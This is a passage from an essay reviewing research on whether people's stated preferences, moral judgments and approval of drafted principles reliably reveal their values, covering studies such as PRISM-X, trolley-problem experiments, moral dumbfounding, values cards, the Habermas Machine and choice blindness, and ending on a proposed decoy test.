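For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited the PRISM participants to return in 2025 and try AI systems adapted to them. The 530 who returned each talked to four systems side by side without knowing which was which. One was a generic system, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The researchers trained a second version of it on everyone's earlier ratings, and a third that also learned a separate representation of each person from that person's ratings. The fourth was a Llama model that received a written profile of the user but no further training.

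| System | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the generic system (0–100 scale) | Average length of first answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Training on ratings clearly beat giving the model a profile, but most of the gain came from pooling everyone's ratings. Adapting the system to the individual added only about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale.

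This does not prove that judgments are a better guide than statements, because the profiles did not simply contain what people had said they wanted. Half the participants had a profile that listed only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. For the rest, GPT-4o had written a summary of the person's demographics, written preferences, earlier conversations and ratings. That summary mixed statements with judgments, and the person never checked it.

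Systems with a demographic profile received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those with a summary and 65 for the individually trained system. The individually trained system scored about 6 points more than the generic one, so the generic system must have averaged about 59 too. The summaries seem to have made little difference, while the demographic facts alone made the answers worse. Demographic information also lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' predictions.

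Answer length explains some of the remaining gap. The systems with profiles gave the shortest answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favorite by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the systems with profiles were no longer significantly less likely than the generic one to produce the favorite. A fairer test of how well people can state their preferences would give a capable model each person's own description of what they want and keep the answers equally long.

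Kirk and colleagues also showed participants the description they had written two years earlier and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Although most now used AI much more often, 92% said it did. This is encouraging, but agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and people may hesitate to disown their own words. Participants could also edit the text, and 46.8% did, so at least 38% must have agreed that the statement still fitted and then changed it. Most edits were small, but they suggest that people sometimes approve a text even when they have something to add.

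### When a statement may be the better guide

In PRISM-X, what people rewarded also depended on which behavior the researchers looked at. Besides asking for ratings, they recorded which system people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each one. Ratings and the amount people said they would pay for a subscription pointed to the same favorite 72% of the time. But these explicit measures agreed with the behavioral records only about 30 to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four systems. Someone may write more to a system because they enjoy it, or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

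The same ambiguity affects any service that treats attention as a sign of what people want. Suppose someone says they want to spend ten minutes on a video app before bed but usually spends an hour. A recommendation system that learns from viewing time will favor the videos that keep them watching, even if they regret most of that hour. The better the system gets at keeping them watching, the more strongly their behavior suggests that they want those videos. Their statement adds information missing from the viewing record, that they would rather have stopped.

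Habit and inertia can also make people act differently from what they prefer, as when a new default raised enrollment in retirement plans. If the workers had been asked whether they wanted to save, their answers might have changed less than their enrollment did.

People also tend to prefer systems that ask what they want over systems that infer it. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated personalization that uses their explicit ratings or stated preferences 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer their wishes from sources such as chat history or psychological traits 53. These scores are themselves stated preferences, and people often accept services that use the methods they say they dislike. They may not mind the methods much, or they may have few alternatives.

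Statements can mislead too. Some people say they want to watch documentaries because it sounds better than the truth, and the person with the video app may underestimate how much they enjoy it. To tell whether the statement or the behavior is more accurate, a researcher would need other evidence, such as how people feel the next morning about the hour they spent watching, or whether they choose to limit their viewing in advance. Installing a timer that closes the app after ten minutes is also a revealed preference, and it supports what the person said. But if they keep switching the timer off and are glad the next day that they did, their viewing record was probably the better guide.

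## Moral judgments whose principles people cannot state

Moral psychologists have found that people reliably follow some principles they struggle to state. Their main method is to show people two stories that differ in a single respect. If people judge one story more harshly, the principle behind their judgments must refer to that difference. Researchers can then check whether people mention the difference when they explain their judgments.

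### One boxcar and three principles

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used this method with 332 visitors to a website. Participants rated what the main character of each story did, or failed to do, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 matched pairs, six for each of three principles. The action principle holds that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. The intention principle holds that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle holds that harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

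In one set of stories, a runaway boxcar is about to hit five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, and the man's body slows the boxcar enough to save the five. The other stories each change one feature of Evan's. Jeff sees that the man is about to drop and does not pull the lever that would prevent it. Frank pushes the man off the bridge by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, which saves the five, but the lever also drops a man onto that track. Dennis would have saved the five even if the man had not been there, whereas Evan needed the man's body to slow the boxcar.

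On average, participants rated Evan's act 0.70 points less permissible than Jeff's failure to act and 0.50 points less permissible than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's push 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's use of the lever. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed in the direction that fit the principle, and by more than chance would explain.

The researchers then chose up to five pairs of stories in which a participant's ratings had followed a principle, showed the two stories in each pair side by side and asked the participant to justify the difference in ratings. They counted a justification as adequate if it cited any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, but 95% of the adequate justifications relied on the principle under test. The table covers 526 justifications, some of which fit more than one row.

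| Response | Action principle | Intention principle | Contact principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an adequate justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify the ratings, or could not | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

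### Following a principle without stating it

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could justify ratings that followed the intention principle. Some of the others may have followed it only through careless rating, and so been puzzled when asked why. In one intention pair, the average difference between the two stories' ratings was only 0.24 points, and the ratings varied so widely that some people must have rated the stories the other way round.

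Careless ratings cannot explain the whole result, though. The average difference was almost the same for the intention pairs (0.46 points) as for the contact pairs (0.47), yet people justified their ratings nearly twice as often for the contact pairs. Cushman and colleagues also think that people invented many of the mistakes they blamed. Mistakes should be equally common in all the stories, but people blamed a mistake or added facts after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged and only 5% of the action pairs. This argument is weaker, because someone who sees a real difference between two stories can cite it instead of blaming a mistake.

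### Stating a principle and disowning it

People could usually identify the contact principle and rarely said they were unsure, but some would not endorse it. One participant guessed that pulling a lever had seemed more passive than pushing a man, then added, "that view is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues suggest that people noticed the role of contact only when they looked back at their ratings, and then decided it was morally irrelevant.

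An AI system trained on these ratings would learn all three principles. It would learn the contact principle about as well as the intention principle, even though some of the people who gave the ratings would reject the contact principle as one of their values. A pattern in someone's judgments is therefore not necessarily a value they endorse. The judgments revealed the principle, but people had to see it in words, or at least bring it to mind, before they could reject it.

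### The comparison with grammar

The boxcar stories specified whether a harm was intended, but other features of a story can also influence judgments. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave about 5,000 people a similar test in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, using two stories designed to isolate the intention principle, which philosophers call the principle of double effect. In both, a man throws a switch that sends a runaway train onto a side track, killing one person and saving five. In Ned's story, the person's body slows the train. In Oscar's, a heavy object slows it, and the person happens to be standing in front of the object.

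Among people who saw one of these stories first, 56% said that Ned could throw the switch and 72% said that Oscar could. The difference appeared in every group large enough to test, including people of different ages, religions and levels of education, although most participants came from English-speaking countries.

Only 5.8% of people who judged both stories in one session treated them differently, probably because the stories look so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one story and had either forbidden Ned's act or allowed Oscar's. An average of 20 weeks after their first answer, 207 people judged the other story, and 68 of them (33%) had now forbidden Ned's act and allowed Oscar's. The researchers set aside 45 of the 68 because they had left the justification blank or added facts to the story. Only three of the remaining 23 gave an adequate justification.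 Because the group was so small, the true rate of adequate justification could be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

Some of the 68 may have changed their minds over those months, but probably not many. Since 72% allowed Oscar's act and 56% allowed Ned's, at least 16 in every 100 people must allow Oscar's act but forbid Ned's. That comes to about 28% among people who had forbidden Ned's act (44 in 100) or allowed Oscar's (72 in 100), not far below the 33% the researchers found.

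Hauser and colleagues also used a better-known pair of stories. In one, 89% of people said it was permissible for a passenger to turn a train toward one person to save five. In the other, only 11% said it was permissible for a bystander to shove a man in front of the train to save five. Of 330 usable explanations for the different judgments, 30% were adequate, even though the researchers accepted any factual difference between the stories. People who had read moral philosophy judged the stories almost exactly as others did, but 41% of them gave an adequate explanation, compared with 27% of the rest. Reading moral philosophy seems to have helped people state a distinction they were already making.

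The legal scholar John Mikhail, one of the study's authors, develops the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of moral judgment to grammar. English speakers notice at once that "a red big car" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Hauser and colleagues make a similar distinction between operative principles, which produce people's judgments, and expressed principles, which people cite. If the comparison holds, researchers would learn more about people's moral principles by collecting their judgments and working out the rules than by asking people to state them.

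The comparison with grammar may explain how people can follow a principle they cannot state, but it gives no reason to think the principle is a good one, so it is less helpful in deciding which judgments to trust. How people speak largely determines what is correct in their language, so an English speaker who learns the rule about adjectives has no reason to call it a mistake. But some participants did call the contact principle a mistake once they noticed it.

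### Judgments without reasons

Moral dumbfounding means holding to a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason for it. The best-known evidence comes from a small study by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), described in *Moral dumbfounding*, a university report that was never peer reviewed. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, a thesis by the psychologist Cillian McHugh, gives the study's final sample as 30 people. In one of the study's stories, Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on vacation from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When participants objected, an interviewer responded mainly by pointing out that nobody had been harmed.

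Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that the share of participants who found the act acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Some of the 68% who still disapproved at the end may have had good reasons, so that figure is not the rate of dumbfounding. McHugh's thesis notes that the original report gives no rule for deciding who was dumbfounded.

The story also tests whether people can justify a principle, whereas the boxcar stories test whether they can state one. Cushman and colleagues point out that "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex" fully accounts for people's judgments, and anyone can state that principle. Participants had trouble saying why it should still apply when the usual reasons for it were missing. Someone who can state the action principle might have the same trouble explaining why acting is worse than failing to act. Dumbfounding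 is therefore evidence that people cannot always justify a principle, which is harder than stating one.

### Whether people had reasons after all

Royzman and colleagues argue that most participants had reasons for their judgments but the interview stopped them from using those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

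The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. These 21 could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their judgment. But the average number of listed reasons given by the students who disapproved fell from about two to 0.3. Many even dropped the reason that the act could have caused harm, though the interviewer had not argued against it. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

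These students showed the usual signs of dumbfounding. Yet at the end, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to give up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

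In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues tried to count only people who had no available reason to condemn the act. They excluded anyone who expected the act to cause harm, and anyone who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. That left 14 students, four of whom had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew the judgment, one decided that harmless acts could be wrong after all, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept his judgment and could not or would not resolve the inconsistency with his earlier answers. The researchers therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

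### Why the rates differ

McHugh and colleagues have defended dumbfounding in several papers, but found lower rates than the original study seemed to imply. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they interviewed people about four stories. Participants admitted to having no reason 17% of the time and fell back on declarations such as "it's just wrong" 9% of the time. In computer versions of the task, the rate depended on the answers offered. Many people picked a declaration that the act was simply wrong when it was an option. When the researchers replaced it with an admission of having no reason, the rate fell to 20% among students and 16% among online participants. Including people who typed something like "it's just wrong" in their own words raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

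People who say "it's just wrong" may have no reason, or may believe that some acts are wrong in themselves. Royzman and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. People who said something like this about the siblings were more likely to say, in a separate survey, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it causes no harm. Admitting to having no reason is a clearer sign of dumbfounding, though someone might also choose that answer to avoid typing an explanation.

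In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues used the stricter measure and tested the exclusions that Royzman and colleagues had introduced. They object that people may accept a reason that played no part in their judgment. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a reason not to go, but it did not cause Pat's decision. McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both written down a reason themselves and later endorsed it. In an even stricter version, they counted a belief that the act was harmful only if people applied the same standard elsewhere, for example by condemning boxing and contact sports.

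The largest of their three studies had 502 participants and used the story of the siblings.

| People excluded | People remaining | Number dumbfounded | Share of those remaining | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 502 | 88 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Those who endorsed a reason (the rule of Royzman and colleagues) | 84 | 9 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Those who wrote down and endorsed a reason | 294 | 52 | 17.7% | 10.4% |
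| The same, but harm counts only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 | 20.0% | 13.7% |

The two teams found similar rates but drew different conclusions. In McHugh and colleagues' study, 25 of the 84 people who endorsed neither reason (30%) still condemned the act. In Royzman and colleagues' study, four of 14 (29%) did so before the follow-up interviews. McHugh and colleagues then counted only the nine of their 25 who admitted to having no reason, while Royzman and colleagues questioned their four until one was left. McHugh and colleagues object that pointing out people's inconsistencies puts pressure on them to change their answers. If so, pressure may have lowered the rate in Royzman and colleagues' interviews, just as it may have raised it in the original study.

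McHugh and colleagues defend their rule by noting that 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a reason for condemning it. Endorsing a reason therefore does not show that someone acted on it. Their rule excludes only seven of the 125, which they count as an improvement. But people who see nothing wrong with an act seldom write down a reason to condemn it, so requiring a written reason almost guaranteed this result. The consistency test is also very demanding. Someone can reasonably think that a risk of harm counts against incest without thinking that boxing is wrong. In an earlier study, only one of 111 participants met every condition.

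The researchers also found that people often accepted a reason they had not been able to supply. Of the 88 people who said they couldn't think of a reason, 79 (90%) endorsed at least one of the two reasons when the researchers asked about them directly. Among people who saw nothing wrong, only 53% did, so the higher rate was probably not just due to a habit of agreeing. Whether the reason had caused the judgment matters for a theory of moral psychology, but someone drafting a statement of values for people to approve may care more about whether those people accept the reason now.

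### How far to trust a judgment that people cannot explain

If people unconsciously grasp a sound principle, their judgments deserve more trust than their explanations. The intention principle is a plausible candidate, since philosophers have developed detailed versions of it and some defend them. But neither consistent judgments nor wide agreement can show that a principle is sound. People also followed the contact principle in almost every pair, and some rejected it as soon as they noticed it.

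McHugh and his colleagues propose in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021) that people learn to class acts as wrong through repetition, and *Just wrong?* (2023) applies this explanation to dumbfounding. On this account, people treat taboo acts as wrong throughout their lives but rarely discuss them, so the judgment becomes automatic without any reasons attached. Such a habit can still be a good rule of thumb. When Royzman and colleagues asked people why breaking a moral norm is wrong even if it harms nobody, 71% appealed to bad consequences in general. These people are defending the rule as a whole, so an example of a harmless violation does not refute them. The judgment is most trustworthy in ordinary cases like those in which people learned the rule, and less trustworthy for a story that a psychologist has designed to remove everything that usually makes the act harmful.

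People who don't believe the story are judging a different act from the one the researchers had in mind. Their judgment may be sensible, but it is little evidence of what they think of harmless incest. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, 2019) add that people may believe nobody was harmed and still object to the risk, as they would with a drunk driver who got home safely. In one of their experiments, 205 people read a version of the story about first cousins and a separate story about someone who eats human flesh. People who thought the act had been more likely to cause harm also considered it more wrong, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.57.

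Disgust, however, was more closely related to these judgments, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.71. The published correlations can be used to separate the two influences. Among people who felt equally disgusted, the correlation between perceived risk and wrongness falls to about 0.18 for the cousins and 0.31 for the cannibalism story. Among people who saw equal risk, the correlation between disgust and wrongness is still about 0.67 and 0.58. Royzman and colleagues, by contrast, found that beliefs about harm to the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval and that disgust added little. The results may differ because Royzman and colleagues asked about physical disgust, whereas people who say in a survey that they are "disgusted" may partly mean that they disapprove.

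The best evidence that risk matters is another experiment by Stanley and colleagues, in which drawing people's attention to harms that could have occurred made them judge the acts more severely. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that disapproval can also lead people to expect harm. Anyone who learns values from people's judgments should therefore ask people what they expect to happen as well as what they think of it. If someone rejects an option because they expect harm, better information could change their judgment without changing their values.

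A person may also have a good reason that is hard to put into words, or hard to say to a skeptical interviewer. The judgment can then be sound, and the person may only need more time or less pressure to explain it. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a study of 1,686 people in which those given extra mental demands were less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but the demands did not lead them to change their judgments. Of four earlier studies by McHugh and colleagues, only two found that fewer people gave reasons under such demands.

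The larger study suggests that producing a reason takes effort and that people can keep a judgment without making that effort. It does not show whether they had a reason to begin with. Someone who needs time to produce a reason may be recalling an argument they worked out years ago or inventing one for the first time.

Thinking about reasons can also change moral judgments, as it changed students' preferences among jams. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long they deliberated. The effect on the weight they gave to consequences varied between experiments. A researcher who asks for reasons may therefore get an explanation of a new judgment instead of the original one, and would need to record the judgment before and after asking.

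## Whether people recognize a principle or standard they did not write

Most people who could not think of a reason to condemn the siblings in the dumbfounding studies accepted one when researchers suggested it. An AI that drafts a statement of human values relies on the same ability, because people have to recognize their values in someone else's words. But accepting a written principle differs from choosing between outcomes people can see, such as two summaries, because they have to foresee what the principle implies in cases they haven't been shown.

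### Standards that people discover by grading

For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build products with language models as they set a standard for an AI's work. The AI had to pick out the names of things, such as companies, from 100 tweets. A second language model suggested criteria for judging the results, and participants could edit, delete or add criteria. Participants then marked results as good or bad, and the software chose the automatic checks that best matched their marks.

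Five of the nine wanted to change their criteria as they graded. Two had a rule that everything the AI extracted must be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any result that broke it. After seeing how much the results varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad results they hadn't thought of before. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

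Participants could also accept the same sentence but interpret it differently. All nine had a criterion against hashtags in the results. One took it to mean that the AI should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted the AI to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade results, but they work out those criteria by grading. The study was small and gave participants little time to revise their criteria, so it can't show whether the criteria would eventually have stopped changing. The researchers doubt they would have, because the criteria depended on what the AI happened to produce. The changes also may not all have been improvements. The people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have learned what they wanted,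 or they may have settled for what the AI could do.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. But their ratings of how well the resulting checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Some of the mismatch came from turning the criteria into checks, but the contrast suggests that people can like a standard before they know how it will work in practice. Anyone who asks people to approve a standard should therefore show them the results of applying it, and ask again if the AI's output changes.

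### A principle that fails on a case

The survey in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) included a principle very similar to the claim that it is wrong to do anything that might harm innocent people. A reader might think of bombing a town, or of selling a drug that the maker knows to be dangerous, and readily agree.

Suppose an ambulance driver runs a red light to reach someone having a heart attack. The driver might hit a pedestrian, so the principle forbids running the light. Most readers would presumably want the driver to go. When they read the principle, they had pictured serious and likely harm, but the word "might" covers any risk at all.

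The reader could amend the principle to allow a risky action when it is likely to prevent much more harm than it causes. That permits the ambulance, but it also lets Frank push a man off a footbridge to save five others, which many people reject. To rule that out, the reader might add that nobody may use a person as a means to an end. This is the intention principle, which many people follow but struggle to state. Each amendment fixes the case that prompted it, but the reader has to think of other cases to find out what else it changed.

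A reader can easily miss the cases where they would reject a principle's verdict. If they would reject it in 5% of cases and they think of three cases at random, there is about an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of the three reveals the problem. They would need to consider 59 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad verdict. In practice the odds are probably worse, because the cases that come to mind first tend to be the ones the principle was written for. An AI that drafts principles could help by searching for awkward cases and showing them next to the draft.

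### Drafts written from what people say

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot draft statements of 500 Americans' values. The sample was representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask an AI, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what the AI should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, such as whether the AI could help the person find people with more life experience.

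The process produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the overall result was fair. People liked the process, but they could keep editing a card until they were satisfied with it, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. The researchers had not yet trained an AI on the cards, so people were approving a description of what an AI should consider, not the answers it would lead to.

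Participants also helped rank the values. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. It contained only one small loop, in which following the links leads back to the starting value.

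Some of that consistency may come from GPT-4 rather than from the participants. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. Having participants also read equally persuasive stories about moves in the opposite direction would test how much their answers depended on the values rather than the storytelling.

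*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups. Each member of a small group spends five minutes writing an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system puts forward the statements that do best in a simulated election. Members rank these and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

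In 75 groups, the researchers also had one member write a statement for the others and promised that member a bonus whenever the group preferred it. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the member's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group's opinions.

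A less prominent result bears more directly on whether people recognize their views better than they state them. At the end of a discussion, participants said whether the final group statement or their own original opinion better expressed what they now thought, and they chose the group statement 66.6% of the time. Some had changed their minds, but in 60.3% of cases people reported no change. Even if everyone in the other 39.7% chose the group statement, the remaining 26.9 percentage points must have come from people who reported no change. So at least about 45% of those people thought a text they had not written expressed their view better than their own did.

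This is good evidence that people can find their views in someone else's words, though the comparison gave the AI an advantage. People's own opinions averaged 65 words, while the AI could draw on everyone's arguments and criticisms to write the group statement. People may also think a text expresses their view better because it is well written.

In the study by Tessler and colleagues, people consistently preferred the revised statements to the initial ones (64 to 68% of the time), perhaps only because they had put more work into them by then. To test this, the researchers ran a further experiment in which 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the system that was given their criticisms and some from a version that was not. People ranked the statements informed by their criticisms higher, so they were responding to the content and not just to having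 taken part.

Drafts can also change the views they are meant to express. After using the system, groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement on average, where 100 points means that everyone is on the same side. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move. If a draft helps persuade someone, their later approval is weaker evidence of what they thought before. The system also predicts which statements people will rank highly, and a different test would be needed to show that a statement predicts their decisions in cases it doesn't mention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that little research has measured how well AI systems do this kind of work.

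### Principles recovered from choices

Other systems draft principles from what people choose. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to suggest principles that would explain each choice people had made between two AI answers. Their software merged similar principles, tested how well each one helped a model reproduce the choices, and kept the best.

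These principles can be tested on new choices, but language models have already learned what people usually like, so they predict many choices well without any principles. On ordinary data, adding the principles made almost no difference. The researchers therefore reversed every choice. Without principles, the model's answers matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With principles drafted from 65 of the reversed choices, its answers matched 66% of a separate set of 65.

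A much simpler instruction might have matched this apparently large improvement. A model that matches 27% of reversed choices would match about 73% if it always picked the answer it would otherwise reject. The experiment therefore shows that written principles can carry the general direction of a set of preferences over to new cases, but not that they capture anything more specific about the people who made the choices.

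A smaller test does look at individuals. The researchers drafted three principles for each of two people, who had made only 9 and 12 choices. Each person's principles helped predict that person's choices but not the other's. With so few choices, though, they had to test the principles on the same choices they had used to draft them.

People might reject principles that predict their choices, such as the contact principle. Under one candidate principle, the model had to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". This matched about 57% of choices in one large dataset and 58% in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues note that different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that a list doesn't show whether anyone used its principles.

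*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses software to find ways in which pairs of answers regularly differ, such as whether they use emojis or refuse a request. A language model describes each difference in words, and a statistical model estimates how strongly each one is linked to people's choices. Across seven datasets, these differences predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.766. Using about four differences per pair, the method achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. However, the predictions used the software's numerical measurements, which the written descriptions only approximate.

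One of the datasets includes people's explanations of their choices, which the software did not receive. An AI judge matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one difference that the software had detected between the two answers. It matched 33.3% when given four differences picked at random from those absent from the pair. After the usual correction for guessing, about 41% of explanations matched. People therefore often named a real difference between the answers, although it may not have been the one that decided their choice.

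In the same dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than answers that didn't. Few people would accept "avoid eco-friendly suggestions" as one of their values. Some may dislike such suggestions more than they would admit, but others may only have wanted an answer to their question. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the choices alone, so they would have to show people the proposed principle and ask whether they accept it.

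### Defending answers they never gave

One problem with asking people is that they sometimes accept words that contradict what they have just said. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected, then ask them why they chose it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph.

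People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting swaps they reported only afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. They explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

Hall and colleagues applied the idea to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate how much they agreed with 12 statements, from 1 to 9. Some people saw general principles, and others saw current issues such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden slip of paper had come off, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. Participants read three statements aloud and explained their ratings, without knowing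 that the researchers had reversed two of them.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either immediately or when the researchers questioned them afterwards. But 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings of 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

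The experiment is a warning for any system that tells people what they believe. Participants probably trusted a form they had filled in themselves, and the experimenter read their supposed view back to them before asking for reasons. People might trust an AI's summary of their opinions in the same way. They could be more skeptical of a draft that doesn't claim to report what they said.

Other studies have found the effect, but how often people notice the changes varies widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people noticed 40.5% of changes to their ratings. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people noticed fewer swaps when the faces were sad. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that when people made decisions about a person's identity, warnings helped them notice changes sooner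 but not more often.

The most serious objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapping eight of each person's choices. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs.

| Study | What people judged | Swaps noticed aloud at the time | Swaps noticed then or identified later |
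|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Neutral faces | – | 34% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Sad faces | – | 18% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | Identity | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs | 56% | 92% |

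Ten of the 41 people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but they later identified about as many swaps as everyone else did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People rarely picked out pairs that the researchers hadn't swapped, so they weren't guessing. Some might have worked out the answers afterwards, by remembering which picture they had seen and realizing that they would have preferred the other. But people's pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even when they said nothing, which suggests that many noticed at the time.

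This explanation fits the moral survey less well. Hall and colleagues also revealed their trick and asked people whether they had suspected anything, but few more said they had. Their survey relied on a convincing physical trick, whereas participants in the photograph study could easily blame a wrong key or a computer error. The results may also differ partly because Grassi and colleagues tested people's memory of each pair instead of asking whether they had felt something was wrong.

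Under either explanation, people's approval is weak evidence that a draft states their views correctly, since they may have missed an error or noticed it but been too polite or too puzzled to object. Asking how confident they are might help. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people were less confident about reversed answers even when they hadn't detected the reversal. Unlike earlier work in Sweden, the study found no change in how people intended to vote, so accepting a reversed answer doesn't necessarily have a lasting effect.

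### A test with decoys

A better test of recognition would include decoys, lists of principles that don't describe the person reading them. Each participant would first judge 60 concrete cases. An AI would draft a short list of principles from 40 of those verdicts, and the researchers would set the other 20 aside. The participant would then read several lists, including decoys, without knowing where they came from, and accept or reject each one.

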